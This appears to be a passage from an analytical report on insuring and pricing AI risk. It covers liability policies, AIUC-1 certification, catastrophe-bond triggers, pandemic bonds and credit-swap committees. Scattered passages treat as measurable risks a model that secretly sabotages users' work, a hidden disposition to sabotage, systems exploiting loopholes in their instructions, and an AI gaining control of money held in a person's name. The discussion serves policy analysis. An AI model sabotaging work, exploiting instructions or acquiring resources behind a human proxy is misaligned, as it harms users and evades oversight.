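| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aiSure, sold by Mosaic | The model misses its guaranteed accuracy | Comparison with real outcomes | €15m |
| Armilla, 2025 | A legal claim, and performance below the initial level | A court or settlement, then the insurer | Not reported |
| Armilla, 2026 | A claim by a third party, or a regulatory investigation | A court, regulator or settlement | $25m |

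There is little evidence on how these policies work when something goes wrong. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that the aiSure concept had claims experience behind it, but he gave no figures, and Armilla does not appear to have published any.

A falsified safety test or a model's hidden disposition to sabotage causes no loss that anyone can sue over until the model does harm. An insurance policy that pays only after a claim gives the lab a reason to prevent harm that a victim can prove, but much less reason to prevent anything else.

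### Tests that set the premium

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, certifies agents against it before any loss occurs, and arranges insurance for those that pass. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the cost and availability of the insurance depend on the audit results. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* puts the maximum cover at $50m.

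ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to take out an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. Its agents went through 5,835 tests, many modelled on real failures, in 14 risk categories. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a company must pass performance tests every quarter to keep its certificate. Several of them, including Trout, disclose that they work for AIUC.

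A failed test affects whether a company can get insurance and how much it pays for it, but doesn't trigger a payout. This can restore some of the incentive for safety work that insurance takes away. In the $10m order, an insurer that covered 80% of a $7.5m payment, and charged the same premium whatever the lab did, left the lab with only $0.12m to gain from $0.6m of safety work. Suppose instead that the insurer can tell from tests whether the lab has done the work, and charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium is then $0.6m without the work and $0.12m with it. By doing the work, the lab saves $0.48m on the premium and $0.12m on its own expected share of the payment, which together just cover the $0.6m cost.

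The lab would need a discount of 80% to save $0.6m in total. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for good security in cyber insurance and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. A 25% discount would save the lab $0.27m in total, and a 40% discount would save it $0.36m.

The discount also works only if the tests distinguish careful labs from careless ones. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that a company can satisfy parts of the standard with documents alone. A certificate can also go out of date. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to an international body of financial regulators, recommends a new assessment whenever the underlying model, its instructions or its permissions change significantly.

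Trout and colleagues argue that insurers are better judges than ordinary auditors because insurers lose money when they are wrong. This is a good argument for an insurer that pays claims from its own funds, but a weaker one for a company that earns fees from certificates while other insurers carry the risk, because that company loses a sale whenever it fails an applicant. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry also suspect AIUC of overstating the danger to sell specialist cover.

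### Why other insurers are leaving AI out

Most businesses have never bought AI insurance but may have it without knowing, because an ordinary liability policy that does not mention AI may still cover an accident that AI causes. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues estimate that it makes up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI-related losses from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced forms that let them exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and others filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. But Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that several insurers say they have no current plans to use the exclusions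 they have filed, though they could still add them when a policy comes up for renewal. Other insurers keep the cover but limit it. A broker told the Financial Times that a $5m technology policy might pay no more than $25,000 for AI-related losses.

Insurers use these exclusions partly because they never charged for the risk, and partly because past claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months. The most serious concern, which Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan also emphasise, is that one fault could cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1m claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10m a year, and more than $20m in fewer than one year in 500. If all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw causes all the claims, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other.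 The average annual payout is the same, but a $1bn year could bankrupt the insurer. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for the models that businesses build on.

They therefore recommend that policies sold to those businesses exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, at least for now. That may be sensible for insurers, but it removes the part of the risk that a lab's safety work can reduce. The remaining cover would reward businesses for setting up the model carefully and give the lab almost no additional reason to make it safe. Losses of $1bn are also far beyond the limits of any current policy, so some people have proposed selling investors bonds that cover AI disasters.

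Such an exclusion creates a new verification problem, because somebody has to decide whether a false answer came from the lab's model or from how the business set it up. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same request on the bare model, then checking the business's instructions and the documents it supplied. This requires detailed logs, but Li, an actuary, observes that the audit trail for AI agents is limited. Li also observes that the same agent can behave differently on the same task, so repeating the request exactly may not reproduce the error.

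AIUC recommends recording what an agent received, which tools it used, what permissions it had and what happened as a result. It advises against relying on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its decision. This is sound advice for a contract, since a court can check a record of a bank transfer against the bank's own books.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

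Better records would let a court verify more of a model's behaviour, but not all of it. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that basing payment on the measurable part alone can be worse than paying a flat fee.

In the multitask model, an agent (a person or firm working for somebody else) divides its effort between several tasks, and more effort on one makes effort on the others harder. If pay depends on only one task, the agent moves effort towards it. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

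For an agent that does not mind risk and has one measured and one unmeasured task, the best rate of pay per unit of measured work is

b = B₁ − k × B₂.

B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The agent drops k units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. If the agent dislikes risk and the measurement is noisy, the best rate is closer to zero. Holmström and Milgrom also show that if the unmeasured task is essential, and the agent would do a reasonable amount of work for a flat fee, the best rate can be zero even when the other task can be measured perfectly.

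Suppose each extra resolution saves a business $4 in staff time. The vendor can get ten more resolutions by letting its agent answer questions it is unsure about, but one of those ten answers will be false and go unnoticed for months, so k is 0.1. If a false answer eventually costs the business $30, the best rate is $4 − 0.1 × $30, or $1 per resolution. If it costs $50, the formula gives minus $1, and the business would do better with a flat fee than with any price per resolution.

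If a safety contract pays a lab a bonus when its model refuses 99% of the dangerous requests on a list, the lab has a reason to move researchers from the search for hidden sabotage, which nobody can score, to work on refusals.

### A bonus for few incidents

Incident counts are an especially risky measure because the lab being paid often controls the count. Suppose a customer offers a lab a yearly bonus of $1m, less $50,000 for each safety incident the lab reports. The model causes 20 incidents a year, and the lab's monitoring finds 16, all of which the lab reports. A reported incident costs the customer $100,000, because the customer can act quickly, while an unreported one costs $300,000.

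The lab could spend $400,000 on safety work that prevents a quarter of the incidents. It could instead save $100,000 by cutting back its monitoring, and would then find only four incidents in 20.

| Lab's choice | Incidents | Reported | Bonus | Bonus after costs and savings | Customer's loss from incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 20 | 16 | $0.2m | $0.2m | $2.8m |
| More safety work | 15 | 12 | $0.4m | $0 | $2.1m |
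| Less monitoring | 20 | 4 | $0.8m | $0.9m | $5.2m |

The safety work is worth doing, since it would cost $0.4m and save the customer $0.7m. But the lab does best by cutting its monitoring. Reported incidents then fall by three quarters without the lab having to lie, because it detects fewer of them. Real incidents do not fall at all, and the customer pays a bigger bonus while its losses nearly double.

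A larger bonus doesn't help. If the customer tripled all the amounts, to a $3m bonus less $150,000 per report, the safety work would pay for itself under the old monitoring. But the lab would gain far more by cutting the monitoring, and preventing five incidents would then remove only one report. The lab would gain $150,000 from safety work that costs $400,000.

Liability can have a similar effect without any bonus. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that companies hide the findings of investigations into security failures because the findings could show negligence. They propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, so that companies would lose less by being honest.

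The customer could also stop penalising reports and charge the lab only for incidents that the customer first hears about from somebody else. Suppose the customer eventually hears about a quarter of the incidents that the lab does not report. Cutting the monitoring raises unreported incidents from four to 16, so the customer would discover three more on average. Any charge above about $33,000 per discovery would outweigh the $100,000 saving and keep the monitoring in place. The charge would do little for prevention, though, because the safety work reduces unreported incidents only from four to three. It would have to reach $1.6m per discovery before the lab had a reason to do that work.

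## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

In 1992 Hurricane Andrew caused $15.5bn of insured damage in the United States and led to the failure of eight insurance companies, according to the Chicago Fed's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018). Insurers needed more capital than their shareholders could provide, so in 1997 they began selling part of their risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. In 2026 two groups of writers proposed that AI labs do the same.

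A catastrophe bond protects a sponsor, usually an insurer, against a rare disaster. *Catastrophe Bonds* (Braun and Kousky, 2021) describes the usual structure. The sponsor sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells bonds to investors and holds their money as collateral in safe assets such as US Treasury bills. The sponsor pays the company a yearly premium, which investors receive as a coupon, along with the interest on the collateral. If the disaster described in the contract happens, the sponsor gets some or all of the collateral. Otherwise investors get their money back when the bond ends, after three years on average.

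In Arrow's terms, the sponsor buys securities that pay out in the bad state, from sellers who have put up the money in advance. This deals with insolvency, because a lab that could never pay $750m after a disaster could still arrange for the money to be set aside beforehand. But the money belongs to investors, so the lab has a reason to take care only if its premium depends on how careful it is, as with any insurance that covers the whole loss.

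The verifier still matters a great deal. In 2010 an American insurer sponsored a $100m bond through a company called Mariah Re, paying $6.25m a year. Investors would lose a dollar for every dollar of the insurance industry's losses from tornadoes and thunderstorms above $825m. The modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated those losses. By the end of October 2011, after a terrible tornado season, its estimate was $836.6m, which would have cost investors $11.6m. Four weeks later AIR reclassified a Kansas storm as having hit a metropolitan area, where the formula gave losses more weight. The estimate rose to $954.6m and investors lost all $100m.

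### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | What releases the collateral | Usual time to pay | Room for dispute | Basis risk for the sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indemnity | The sponsor's own proven losses | Two to three years | Large | Almost none |
| Industry loss | An outside firm's estimate of all insurers' losses | About three months | Moderate | Moderate |
| Parametric | A physical measurement, such as wind speed | About three months or less | Small | Large |

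An indemnity trigger pays according to the sponsor's own losses, as ordinary insurance does. It fits the sponsor's needs best, and the OECD's *Catastrophe bonds in Asia and the Pacific* reports that it accounted for about 75% of issuance in 2023. But someone has to add up and check the losses, and investors cannot easily see whether the sponsor has become careless about whom it insures or how it settles claims. An industry-loss trigger largely removes this second problem because one insurer has little influence on the industry's total losses. However, the bond may not pay if the sponsor suffers heavy losses in a year when the industry as a whole does not.

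A bond with a parametric trigger pays according to a measurement, regardless of the sponsor's losses. Hurricane Beryl did enough damage in 2024 for Jamaica's prime minister to declare the island a disaster area, but the country's bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025). When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, AIR needed only the storm's path and central pressure to determine the payout, and the US National Hurricane Center had published both. Confirming the full $150m payout took nine days from landfall.

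A well-chosen measurement can reduce the basis risk. After Hurricane Sandy flooded New York's subway, the city's transport authority sponsored a $200m bond that would pay if water reached a certain height at tide gauges. It picked gauges whose readings closely tracked flooding in the tunnels.

Parametric triggers also leave the sponsor with a reason to limit damage. An island that strengthens its roofs gets the same payment after a given storm and keeps whatever it saves on repairs. This reasoning holds only if the sponsor cannot influence the measurement. Jamaica cannot lower the air pressure in a hurricane, but a lab's choices in training and testing affect whether its model causes a disaster. So a parametric trigger would not remove moral hazard from a lab's bond, although it largely does so for a hurricane bond.

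### Coupons tied to a safety index

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, proposes that leading AI labs sponsor catastrophe bonds and pay coupons that depend on how safe the labs are. Daniel Reti has a stake in such a market because he runs a start-up that measures AI risk. Gabriel Weil is a legal scholar.

Each lab would pay a base rate plus a surcharge set by a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for its safety practices. An industry consortium or standards body could build the index from the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Labs would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits. Some labs might buy cover voluntarily because they fear lawsuits, and regulators could require it for a licence, as they do with liability cover for nuclear plants.

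Reti and Weil estimate that disasters would cost investors 2% of the collateral in an average year. Investors will want more than that, since the true risk is so uncertain. The essay expresses the extra as a risk multiple, which has been roughly 2 to 5 for past bonds and which they set at 4 to 6. The yearly coupon is then

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the collateral.

If five labs each paid about $10m a year, their premiums would total $50m. At annual premiums of 10% to 14% of collateral, that would support roughly $350m to $500m of collateral. Reti and Weil call this a floor and think the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years.

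The cover would be expensive, at five to seven times the expected loss. By comparison, Jamaica's new bond pays investors a margin of 6.75%, or 2.7 times its expected annual loss of 2.48%, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026). The 2% figure for AI is a guess. A later article in AI Frontiers called the lack of historical data the core challenge in insuring AI.

The high price strengthens the incentive for safety work. Suppose a lab has $100m of cover and pays six times the expected loss. If safety work cuts the yearly probability of a disaster from 3% to 1%, and the index reflects this accurately, the lab's premium falls from $18m to $6m. The lab saves $12m a year, although investors' expected loss falls by only $2m. This saving doesn't depend on a disaster happening and somebody verifying it.

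But the saving depends on the amount of cover, which may be much smaller than the harm. If the disaster would cost the public $50bn, the same work is worth $1bn a year to the public, and the lab receives 1.2% of that.

Reti and Weil do not choose a single trigger for payment. The bond could pay out after a court awards damages, which would be accurate but slow. It could pay out after a measured event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources on its own. Or it could pay out when AI-related losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but makes careful labs help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

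They think a combination may be the most practical at first, in which a measured event moves the money into escrow and a court then decides whether to release it. The main advantage is that the money would stay available until a lawsuit finished, whereas a three-year bond could otherwise end first and return the money to investors. Victims would not be paid much sooner, because they would still have to wait for the court.

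Reti and Weil also suggest that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, that might mean the risk is higher than labs or regulators assume. It might equally mean that investors could not tell under what conditions they would lose their money. One reader of AI Frontiers objected that the trigger was probably the hard part, and asked what would happen if an AI's money were held in the name of a person who obeyed the AI.

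### Letting the lab write the trigger

In *AI Risk Bonds*, published in *Data and Policy*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose letting each lab write the trigger for its own bond. They are concerned with present-day systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions or give confidently false answers where accuracy matters. They decline to list which events should count, because even developers cannot foresee everything their systems will do and any list would soon be out of date. A lab would have to define the bad outcome before selling its bond. Auditors would rate the definition and the lab's safety practices, and investors would demand a higher yield if they found the definition weak. If the bond were triggered, the collateral would go to the victims.

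In their model, an investor chooses between a safe asset that returns r and a bond that returns R unless the trigger is met. Z is the overall impact of the AI system, which is positive if the system does more good than harm. The threshold τ is a negative number. If Z turns out to be τ or lower, the investor loses everything. Investors believe that Z follows a bell-shaped curve called a logistic distribution, with mean μ and spread s, so they put the probability of a payout at

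p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

Competition among investors pushes R to the point where the bond is exactly as attractive as the safe asset. For an investor who cares only about the average return, R = r/(1 − p). Papyshev and colleagues assume that the investor dislikes risk, which makes R higher but does not change the direction of the results. It also means that if p is too large, nobody will buy the bond at any return.

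Their first proposition is that R falls as μ rises, so a lab that makes its system more beneficial on average can borrow more cheaply. Their second is that R rises with s whenever τ is below μ, as it would be for any system worth selling. A lab therefore also pays less if it discloses more, because disclosure leaves investors less uncertain about what its system will do.

The first three rows of this table illustrate the propositions, assuming a safe return of 4% and an investor who cares only about average returns. The numbers are invented.

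| Case | μ | s | τ | Probability of a payout | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | −10 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Safer system | 15 | 5 | −10 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Better-understood system | 10 | 4 | −10 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Narrower trigger | 10 | 5 | −15 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Nine in ten payout events never proved | 10 | 5 | −10 | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The fourth row shows a serious problem with the proposal, which is that a lab saves exactly as much by moving its threshold from −10 to −15 as by making its system safer. Investors lose money when a bond pays out, so they prefer triggers that are rarely met. They may well charge more for a vague definition, since a court might read it broadly, but they have no reason to charge more for a narrow one. Papyshev and colleagues expect auditors to give weak triggers poor ratings. But investors charge for the risk of losing money, which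 a rating of how well the bond protects victims would not measure. A regulator would probably have to set a minimum standard for triggers.

The model assumes, as Arrow's does, that everyone learns whether Z fell below τ and that the money moves without anyone having to prove it. The last row drops this assumption. If nine in ten payout events never come to light, investors lose their money a tenth as often and accept a yield of 4.2%, so the lab saves more by concealing these events than by working on safety. Dropping the assumption also weakens the second proposition. Disclosure lowers the yield by making a system easier to predict, but it may also raise the yield by making harm easier to prove.

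Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge that auditors cannot predict unforeseeable events. Auditors can certify only that a lab uses good practices for understanding and managing its risks. The lab would also pay them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Papyshev and colleagues reply that financial markets have long faced this problem with credit rating agencies and have several remedies. A neutral body could assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool. Rules could bar auditors from selling the lab other services or taking fees that depend on the result, and an oversight board could review a random sample of reports and punish bias. Judging how well these measures work would require evidence from other markets. They are meant to keep the ratings unbiased, and somebody would still have to decide whether a payout event had happened.

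### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank has already made one large attempt to use catastrophe bonds for a danger that was new to investors and hard to measure. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, it created a fund to get money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. In 2017 it sold $320m of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105m of cover through swap contracts that paid out on the same terms. Donor governments paid the premiums.

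The contracts needed a definition of a pandemic, and the prospectus ran to 386 pages. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these conditions:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since it began.
- There were at least 250 cases, counted over a rolling period, and 250 deaths in the countries covered.
- Tests had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
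- At least two countries had 20 or more deaths each.
- Cases in the countries covered were growing exponentially.

AIR was again the outside calculation agent, and used figures from the World Health Organization (WHO).

The bonds were first tested by an Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed almost 2,300 people. They paid nothing, because the contract required 20 deaths in a second country and Uganda recorded only a few. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* points out that more people may have died in Uganda than the records show. A separate fund of donors' money, which a committee could spend at its discretion, provided $61.4m for this outbreak and an earlier one.

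Covid-19 did trigger the bonds, but slowly. China reported the outbreak on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. AIR first calculated that cases in the relevant countries were not growing fast enough, according to Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in a directory of such deals. In a second report, dated 16 April, AIR found that they were. By then more than 15 weeks had passed and the virus had killed almost 150,000 people worldwide. The bonds paid $132.5m and the swaps $63.3m. The World Bank divided the money among 64 countries, which had received all of it by the end of September.

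Critics said the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid out too late and far too little. In *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, Alloway (2020) reported that Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compared the scheme to insuring his toaster. The World Bank could easily have borrowed the money instead. The Center for Global Development calculated that the bank was paying about $36m a year to insure roughly $430m, when its spending usually changed by more than that from one year to the next. In *The devil's in the detail*, Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed the scheme alongside three others and concluded that flaws in their design and use had kept them from delivering what they promised.

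The World Bank argued that the money came early for the countries it was meant for. When the last condition was met, the world's poorest countries had recorded only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the global total. This is a fair point, although many of those countries had little ability to find and record cases. The countries also received $195.84m in return for $107.2m of premiums, which was lucky, since buyers of insurance lose money on average. Swiss Re and Munich Re, which helped to design the bonds, argued that a first attempt is never perfect and that the risk models could be reused.

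AIR appears to have applied the formula as written, so the formula was the problem. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that investors would not have bought the bonds unless late, complicated triggers made a payout less likely. The narrower trigger in the table above appeals to investors for the same reason. The World Bank wanted the money to reach poor countries, but a lab that sold a bond only because a regulator required it, and that did not expect victims to win in court, would have no more interest than its investors in a trigger that paid promptly.

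### Investors who already own AI shares

Most catastrophe bonds appeal to investors because hurricanes rarely coincide with stock market crashes. But investors lost money on the pandemic bonds in the spring of 2020, just as their other holdings were falling. A manager at Plenum Investments, which had bought some of the bonds, said afterwards that his firm would probably have bought a new series that excluded Covid-19.

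A disaster large enough to trigger AI catastrophe bonds would probably also send AI companies' shares down sharply, so a pension fund that held both would lose money on both. Reti and Weil acknowledge this and suggest that investors could buy the bonds while betting against technology shares.

Hedging an AI catastrophe bond by betting against AI shares can cost more than the bond earns. Suppose a fund holds $10m of the bonds with a 12% coupon, and expects AI shares to halve in a disaster. To cover a total loss on the bonds, it has to bet against $20m of shares. If no disaster happens and the shares rise by 20%, the fund loses $4m on the bet in a year when the bonds earn $1.2m. A fund that owned few AI shares could accept the risk without hedging. The natural buyers are therefore probably specialists with little else at stake in AI, who are a much smaller group than investors in the capital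 markets as a whole.

Investors did not demand an especially high price for pandemic risk in 2017. The safer bonds paid a margin of 6.9% on an expected loss of 3.57%, and the riskier ones paid 11.5% on 7.74%, so both margins were less than twice the expected loss. After Covid-19, investors might well want the higher multiples of expected loss that Reti and Weil assume.

### Measuring an AI disaster

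Some digital events are easy to measure. In August 2026 the insurer AIG began selling a parametric policy for cloud outages (Willard 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). A similar policy could pay when a widely used AI model goes down. Disasters are harder to measure, partly because a trigger has to establish both the damage and its cause.

| Event | Could outsiders measure it? | Main difficulty |
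| --- | --- | --- |
| A model is unavailable for 12 hours | Yes, by sending it requests | Customers' losses vary |
| A stolen model appears online | Yes, by comparing it with a digital fingerprint taken earlier | A thief may keep the copy secret |
| Ten million people lose power for a day | Yes, from grid operators' records | Most power cuts have other causes |
| An AI system gains control of $10m | Rarely | The money may be in a person's name |
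| A model secretly sabotages its users' work | No | Nobody may recognise the sabotage |

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a power cut large enough to trigger a catastrophe bond, including a 0.2% chance of one caused by an AI system. If the bond pays out whatever the cause, nobody has to establish whether AI was responsible, but nine out of ten payouts would have nothing to do with AI. The lab would pay about ten times as much for this cover as for cover against AI-caused power cuts alone. If its safety work halved the risk from AI, the total risk would fall only from 2% to 1.9%, so even a perfectly accurate premium would fall by just 5%.

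If the bond pays only when AI is to blame, a court or expert panel has to decide whether it was, perhaps with the lab's logs as the main evidence, so the bond loses much of the speed of a parametric trigger. AIR could act quickly after Hurricane Melissa because the National Hurricane Center had already measured the storm, but no comparable body measures the harm AI models do.

The closest existing market is for cyber catastrophe bonds, which cover very large losses from hacking and similar events. Willard (2026) reported in *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* that in July 2026 the investment manager Man Group judged that existing bonds could withstand the turbulence over Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. But in September, Evans (2026) noted in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* that there had been no new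 cyber catastrophe bonds that year in the main market, which sells to large institutions. He attributed this to wider conditions in the insurance market.

### Charging for risk without a trigger

A catastrophe bond can't compensate anyone for a disaster that leaves no survivors. Reti and Weil argue that tying coupons to safety would still make extinction less likely, because precautions against smaller disasters also help prevent it. That is plausible for some precautions, such as better security, but a lab could also lower its coupon with work that does nothing to prevent the worst outcomes.

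*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to cover labs' liability for disasters that no insurer will take on, and charge each lab a fee whenever it trains a large model. The fee would depend on experts' estimates of the risk, so nobody would have to verify a disaster before the lab paid.

To encourage honest estimates, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, each expert then does best by answering honestly, provided they believe enough of the others are doing the same. Labs would take part too, because they know the most, but the government could leave out a lab's own estimates when it set that lab's fee. The government would also fine experts who colluded.

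A lab owes the fee even if no disaster has happened, which gives it a reason to act before one does. But the method rewards experts by comparing their answers, so if they all overlooked the same danger, they could answer honestly, collect their rewards and still set the fee far too low.

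## Outside verifiers in other markets: default swaps, sustainability-linked bonds and pollution audits

Papyshev and colleagues suggested neutral assignment and random rechecks to keep the auditors of AI labs' bonds honest. Other markets have tried similar measures or had problems because they lacked them. In credit default swaps, sustainability-linked bonds and factory pollution audits, payments or penalties depend on a third party's verdict.

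### A committee for the whole market

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a borrower's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. The buyer does not have to own any of the debt. After a credit event, an auction sets the debt's value, and the seller pays the difference between that and its face value. If the borrower's bonds fetch 30 cents on the dollar, someone who sold $10m of protection owes $7m.

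Until 2009, each buyer had to send its own seller a notice describing the credit event, and the seller could dispute it. Many firms had bought protection from one party and sold it to another, so one dispute could hold up payments along a whole chain. Since then, five regional Determinations Committees have decided whether a credit event has occurred for everyone who uses the standard contract. The law firm Linklaters reviewed the committees for the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), in *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024). It counted 142 questions in five years, of which the committees had answered about 57% within 30 days, faster than most courts.

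Under ISDA's *Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees Rules* (2023), a determinations committee has up to ten banks, chosen by how much they trade default swaps, and up to five investment firms. Members are unpaid, and some have left because the work is heavy. According to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026), seven banks and three investment firms (Citadel, Elliott and Pimco) now vote in all five regions, and an eighth bank, Mizuho, votes in four. Two clearing houses also take part in most regions but have no vote.

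A committee needs an 80% majority to decide whether a credit event has happened. ISDA (2012) explained that this threshold stops either buyers or sellers of protection from dominating. Four members can block a verdict on a full committee of 15, which needs 12 votes, and three can block one on today's committees of 11, which need nine.

A blocked question goes to three outside reviewers, usually senior lawyers or retired judges. Nobody who has worked for a committee member in the three years before nomination can join the pool. If the members cannot agree unanimously on all three reviewers, they may exclude candidates by an 80% vote, and the committee's secretary fills the remaining places by lot. The reviewers hear both sides and must choose one of the two answers as presented. They must publish their reasons, normally within 12 working days. By 2024 the committees had needed outside reviewers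 only four times.

### Novo Banco

One of those four cases began in Portugal. After Banco Espírito Santo collapsed in 2014, the Bank of Portugal moved the failed bank's healthier business to a new bank, Novo Banco. On 29 December 2015, it moved five bonds back to the failed bank, leaving their holders with claims that investors described as virtually worthless. Euromoney's *Portugal problem stumps Isda* reported that $432m of default swaps on Novo Banco depended on whether the transfer counted as a credit event.

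The standard contract had covered government interventions only since 2014. It defined them to include a mandatory "cancellation, conversion or exchange" of a bond, and "any event which has an analogous effect". Investors argued that replacing a sound debtor with a bankrupt one had the same effect as exchanging good bonds for bad ones. The committee voted 11 to 4 that no credit event had occurred, one vote short of the 12 it needed. A timeline from the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2016) shows that Europe had no approved reviewers then, so the committee had to ask for nominations the next day.

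Beltrami, Hapgood and Rix (2016), in *Novo Banco External Review*, unanimously agreed with the majority. The definition mentioned a "transfer" in the part about changes in who owns a bond, but not in the part about what happens to the bond itself, and they inferred that the drafters had left it out on purpose. The bonds had kept the same terms and identification number. They also reasoned that if the phrase about analogous effects covered every transfer, the careful list before it would have little point. They decided 47 days after the first request.

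The ruling is persuasive as a reading of the contract, but it left investors who had bought protection against government intervention with a large loss and no payment. This is basis risk again, and it came from the definition, so a better panel would not have removed it. According to Orrick, only a unanimous panel could at that time overturn a committee vote of more than 60%, so one of the three reviewers could have preserved the original verdict. The current rules require only a majority.

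Both sides in the Novo Banco case had signed a statement of agreed facts, so the reviewers only had to decide what the contract's wording meant. A dispute about an AI model would often be about the facts themselves, such as whether the model leaked a record. The Determinations Committees would struggle to settle that because they may use only information that is public or that they can publish. According to ISDA's review, a credit event may therefore happen without a committee being able to confirm it. This limit is tolerable for a missed bond payment, which many bondholders notice at once, but it would be much worse for a leak that the lab and the customer both want to keep confidential.

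Unlike the Novo Banco reviewers, the expert panel planned for AGI might have had all the facts about a model but no published definition as detailed as the one the reviewers had to interpret.

### Voting on one's own bets

The members of a Determinations Committee often trade the swaps they rule on. Suppose a fund on the committee has sold $200m of protection on a borrower whose bonds will fetch 30 cents on the dollar. If the committee finds a credit event, the fund loses $140m. The analyst Joshua Rosner, quoted by the NZ Herald, complained that ISDA had given authority over an entire market to the firms with the greatest self-interest. ISDA replied that regulators could see every position.

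Some evidence suggests that members do not simply vote for their own profit. According to IFR's *Shrinking CDS committee sparks questions over US$9trn market's future*, Pimco was one of the largest sellers of protection on Russia, yet it was among 12 firms that voted in 2022 to make sellers pay. But the committee then had 13 members, so the vote would have passed without Pimco, and Pimco could look honest without losing any money by its vote. A better test would be a close vote in which every member's financial positions were public, but the committees publish only the votes.

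Most of the people Linklaters consulted thought the committees usually reached the right answer, though nine of the firms it heard from were committee members. Firms also have a reason to be careful about precedent, because a firm that stretches a definition to avoid paying on Russia may find the same reading used against it when it has bought protection on another borrower.

The formal safeguards are weak. A member has to keep its traders out of the decision, and it usually sends a lawyer. But that lawyer may know how much the firm stands to win or lose, and the rules do not stop the traders from arguing their case to the lawyer. A member with a conflict of interest can abstain only if it, or a company in its group, is the borrower in question. No one outside the firm checks whether it follows its own policies. One regulator reminded Linklaters that the banks that manipulated Libor, a benchmark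 interest rate, also had policies on conflicts of interest.

The 80% rule protects the market more than these policies do. A small group of self-interested members can block a verdict, but the case then goes to three lawyers with no stake in the outcome. Knowledgeable traders can still settle the obvious cases cheaply. The rule doesn't help if nearly all the members have sold protection, since they could reach 80% on their own.

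Reform has been slow because the firms on the committees also have a large say in the rules. ISDA (2024) consulted the market and found broad support for adding up to three independent members. Independent audits of how members handle conflicts of interest did not win approval, according to Ashurst's *ISDA Publishes Charter for CDDC Governance Committee*. ISDA set up a separate governance committee in 2025 to oversee the system, but that committee's initial members included all ten firms that now vote in every region.

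Even so, that committee has moved towards taking the decisions away from traders. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *CDS GC Meeting Minutes 15 October 2025* (2025) record a vote to look for a new administrator, on the premise that market participants would generally stop making the decisions. ISDA (2026) announced in June that S&P Global had won the job and would help carry out the change, but gave no date for it. Funding a neutral body is also a problem, because a proposed fee on each transaction failed to win approval in 2024.

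### Enel's missed target

A sustainability-linked bond pays investors a higher interest rate if the issuing company misses an environmental or social target. Enel, an Italian energy company, sold the first in 2019. The industry's voluntary principles call for an outside reviewer, such as an auditor or environmental consultant, to check progress at least once a year. The issuer normally chooses and pays the reviewer.

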